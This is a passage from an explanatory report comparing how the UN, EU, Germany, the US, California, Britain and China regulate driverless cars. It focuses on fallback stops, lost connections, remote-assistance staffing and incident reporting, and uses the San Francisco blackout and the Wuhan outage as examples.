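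Paragraph 7.3.2.14 concerns whether the manufacturer has tested the car's fallback response enough. The European Commission's proposed guidance on the word "sufficient" leaves out an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, which gives the assessor a lot of discretion. An assessor could accept ten fallback tests or 100. By the formula used earlier for red lights, ten tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, and 100 with a rate of up to 3%.

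Some requirements may not be tested at all. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that the regulation contains requirements without matching instructions for assessing them, according to further working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The UK asked whether to align the requirements and assessment parts, simplify the assessment part or remove it.

Japan warned in October that outsiders have little insight into how an end-to-end network reaches a decision, which makes it hard to reproduce an error or find the cause of a crash. It proposed listing the problems before amending the rules.

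### Where the car stops, and what happens without remote help

Under the UN regulation, a car that cannot continue must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", known in most other rules as a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, it may first ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want the text to state more clearly that the car must stop by itself if there is too little time for a handover.

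The regulation largely lets the manufacturer choose where the car stops. The manufacturer describes the possible end states in its safety case. A Canadian proposal gives "stopped in lane" as one example, along with the hard shoulder and a parking space. A manufacturer could therefore plan for the car to stop in its lane even after losing its connection, as the Wuhan robotaxis may have done, but it would have to convince the authority that this is safe enough.

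The regulation has no specific rule for a lost connection. In May 2026, the working group that drafted it listed remote assistance and connectivity among topics the first version does not address. The text uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Remote termination can ground a fleet by disabling the automated driving feature from afar until someone lifts the order. The regulation does not define the remote help that a stuck car may need to get moving.

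Under the general duties, a car that loses its connection must still obey traffic laws, avoid collisions and fall back safely if it cannot continue. An authority may ask how it would do this. In October, the UK suggested that countries might develop requirements for what a car does when the remote support it expects does not arrive. These requirements would cover both a lost connection and a remote assistant who is too busy to answer.

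Such a rule may take years. The group responsible for the next phase holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### Reports from cars in use

After approval, a manufacturer must keep reporting to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, says the draft requires prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The car must also record data about its automated driving.

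A July 2026 proposal for the guidance counts an occurrence as a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition if the car does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The proposal removed wording about where the car stops. If a safety case says that a disconnected car stops in its lane, a hundred cars could stop in fast lanes without any of them counting as this kind of failure. The stops might still be reportable for another reason, such as a crash. The experts agreed to look later at cases where the stopping place contributes to a collision.

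The UN forum is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027, after the regulation takes effect. The guidance explains the rules but creates no new obligations.

### The EU's rules, and Germany's answer to a lost link

An EU law on driverless cars, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), sets out how authorities approve the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

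As adopted in 2022, the regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a set area or on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it drives. A car that cannot continue must stop in a minimal risk condition, and it may set off again only after the system's own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the problem is gone. A remote operator may help but may not drive the car.

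For valet parking, the regulation lets a system drive the car using equipment in the building, such as position markers and sensors. This fits garages like Stuttgart's. But approving a type of car once does not ensure that a garage operator cleans the garage's cameras or replaces broken ones, so somebody also has to inspect the garage.

EU approval covers the vehicle, while member states keep the right to regulate how driverless services operate. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the risk-reduction requirements in this field cover driving until the car stops. The paper examines the next stage, when the car has to leave the minimal risk condition, which was the hard part in San Francisco and Wuhan.

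Germany has gone further on lost connections. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a driverless car to have a sufficiently stable radio link to its human supervisor. If the link breaks, the car must enter a minimal risk condition, which the act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The car must also stop if it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, and then suggest possible manoeuvres to the supervisor.

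This is the clearest legal rule for a lost connection, and it would not excuse a car that stopped in a fast lane when the hard shoulder beside it was free. Its weakness is that a network failure could make many cars stop at once. If the 829 Waymo cars in San Francisco's blackout area had all lost their connection and looked for a parking space at the same time, they would have needed about 5 km of free kerb, at 6 m per car. The rule also has no effect if the connection works but nobody answers, as apparently happened to most of those cars.

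### US self-certification and the Cybercab

US federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. None requires a test of whether a car stops at a red light, recognises a school bus or copes without a connection. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify that a driverless car meets them without showing that it drives well.

Tesla's Cybercab raises the narrower question of whether a car without manual controls can meet federal standards. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the car as compliant with all "applicable" standards. On 3 September 2026, the agency opened an audit of the process and technical data behind that certification, including how far Tesla relied on its judgment that certain standards do not apply. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars, although Tesla began its service with only a small number.

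The federal standard for car brakes has long required a foot control. A manufacturer could argue that this requirement does not apply to a car with no driver, because it makes no sense there. A regulator could reply that a car without a pedal fails the standard. A company that wants to avoid the argument can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA announced a streamlined procedure for these exemptions in June 2025, according to its presentation *"Driver-Out" Readiness*.

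The agency does not appear to have reached a conclusion. If it finds for Tesla, that will settle whether the Cybercab has the right equipment, but it will not show how the car behaves when its software is unsure.

NHTSA is also revising its standards on gear selection, windscreen defrosting, wipers and lighting to suit automated vehicles. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026 that remove text it considers obsolete. These changes make driverless cars easier to certify but do not add a test of how well they drive.

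The agency can still seek a recall once cars are on the road if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. It has used this power to investigate Tesla's red-light violations and Waymo's school bus violations, both of which the public noticed first.

More specific federal guidance is coming, but it will be voluntary. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and dealings with emergency services. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) began in January as a discussion draft, which has no legal force. It would write a definition of automated driving systems into federal law.

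States fill part of the gap. Texas, where the Cybercab runs, requires state authorisation, but the company itself certifies that its cars can obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition.

### California: permits, hotlines and notices

California requires more before a driverless car may carry the public. A company first tests with a person in the driver's seat. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this person must be able to take over immediately whenever safety requires it. The company then needs one DMV permit to test without a driver and another for general use. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

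A manufacturer must certify that its cars are designed to obey the state's traffic laws, except where breaking one makes people safer. Police used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke the law. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go. Since 1 July 2026, an officer can issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice gives the DMV a record of the violation but carries no fine. The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit. If an officer saw violations like those of Waymo's cars around school buses in Austin, the DMV could therefore learn of them even if the company did not report them.

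The 2026 rules set training and qualification requirements for remote staff. Emergency officials must be able to reach a person within 30 seconds, and they can send a company an electronic order to keep its fleet out of an area.

These rules address phone delays for firefighters, like the 53 minutes the dispatcher spent on hold. They do not appear to limit how long a car may wait for an assistant or to set a minimum number of assistants. A company could answer every hotline call in ten seconds while 240 cars wait for an assistant.

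Orders from officials can also conflict with a vehicle's limits. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes officers directing a driverless truck onto a detour outside its operational design domain. The truck may then have to go to a minimal risk condition, which could mean stopping at the start of the detour. A long truck stopped there could cause a worse blockage than the one the officers were trying to avoid, so the company needs another way to move it.

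Since 2018, California has required companies testing without a driver to maintain a two-way link to the car and monitor it continuously. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* includes a specific code for "loss of communication". The DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025) described such system failures as faults that prevent the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A car that has no fault but is waiting in a queue for help may not count as a system failure, although the CPUC separately collects data on stops of at least two minutes.

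### Britain and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised only if it can travel "safely and legally", where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The act therefore does not require a car to respond correctly to every traffic light, and the government must decide how many errors are acceptable.

The government must base that decision partly on a statement of safety principles. The act requires these principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. No final statement appears to have taken effect yet. In 2025, the government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger services before then.

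For cars with nobody in charge on board, the act provides for a licensed operator that must detect and respond to problems during a journey. This makes Britain's system well suited to fleet failures, because a licence can depend on staffing, backup servers and recovery plans as well as on the car. The government must also consult emergency services that a passenger service is likely to affect before it grants the service a permit. The strictness of the licence conditions will depend on regulations under the act.

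China's mandatory standard for automated driving, due in July 2027, builds on the draft UN text. China's representative told the UN forum in January 2026 that the Chinese standard has additional and more detailed provisions. It probably also includes the UN draft's duties to obey traffic laws and fall back safely. Until the standard is in place, companies depend mainly on city permits, which the central government froze after the Wuhan outage.

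Guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023 call for at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. Waymo has one remote assistant for every 43 cars, though the jobs may differ, since Waymo's assistants only answer questions.

At China's ratio, the 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area would have had 276 people to help them. If every car had sent a question at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about two minutes. But Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty for its whole fleet instead of 70, and the ratio did not prevent the Wuhan outage.

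### Would any of these rules have required proof?

None of these laws clearly required a company to prove in advance that its whole fleet could cope with a blackout or an outage.

| Rules | City blackout with overloaded remote staff | Server or network failure across a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Bars unreasonable disruption, no test of a whole fleet | General fallback duty, no specific rule |
| Germany | No effect while the link works | Each car must stop in the safest possible place |
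| California | Hotline and orders to avoid an area | Two-way link in driverless tests, reports of lost communication |
| Britain | Could become a licence condition | Could become a licence condition |
| China | One remote operator per three taxis | Ratio does not help |
| US federal | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The main reason is that type approval examines a type of car, but whether the queue overloads depends on the whole fleet. Suppose that, while an assistant is free, an assessor sends one car through a junction where the traffic lights are out. The assistant answers within 30 seconds and the car passes. In the earlier San Francisco example, the same car with the same software waits 12 minutes for an answer once the surge has lasted an hour.

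An approval authority could discover this by asking. A safety case for a car that relies on remote help should explain what happens when the help is late, and a safety management audit could cover staffing. But the UN regulation does not require the authority to ask. Even if it did, a company that starts with 50 cars could truthfully report that its assistants answer within seconds, so the authority would need to check again at 500 cars and at 3,000.

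Such a check need not be expensive. While all its cars stay in the depot, a company could send its assistants as many simulated requests as they would receive in an evening and measure how the waiting time grows. To test an outage, it could cut the server connection of some test cars on a closed road and see where they stop. An authority could watch both tests in a day or two. The tests would show whether requests queue up and whether a disconnected car leaves the lane, though they would not reproduce the traffic jams of a real emergency.

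### Flexible rules or prior approval?

The industry's main argument for flexible rules is that designs differ and change quickly. CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, welcomes the UN regulation in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) because it does not tie companies to one technical solution. A rule that required lidar or a detailed map, for instance, could shut out a better method. AAMVA, which represents North American motor vehicle agencies, also prefers rules about what a system must achieve to rules about its design.

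Repeated approvals also take time. Carmakers and suppliers have objected to a UN proposal that they say would make two or three authorities approve the same company's management systems. The Netherlands has suggested checking how a company manages its AI, so that each updated model does not need a new approval.

The case for approving updates quickly is strongest when a company has to repair a fault. Waymo finished installing its first school bus fix by 17 November 2025, within weeks of identifying the cause. If an authority had needed three months to approve the update, Waymo would have had to keep the cars off the road or run the faulty software into the new year. The same review might have caught the August release that introduced the fault, but only if it had included a test beside a stopped school bus.

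Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent review, though it does not object to safety cases themselves. It asked NHTSA to provide for any safety case to be assessed by the agency or independent experts, and to keep enforceable standards as well. It also wants incident reports to include the miles driven and whether the car used remote assistance. With that information, outsiders could judge Waymo's staffing and Tesla's red-light record far better than they can now.

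In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted less strict ones. The survey doesn't show which rules would prevent crashes. The motoring federation FIA supports the UN regulation but cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the regulation is the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

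The industry's argument about speed applies mostly to driving software. The software changes much more often than how many requests a support team can handle, whether there is a second server, or where a car goes when it loses its connection. An authority could require proof of these arrangements before a fleet starts and each time it grows substantially, without delaying software fixes.
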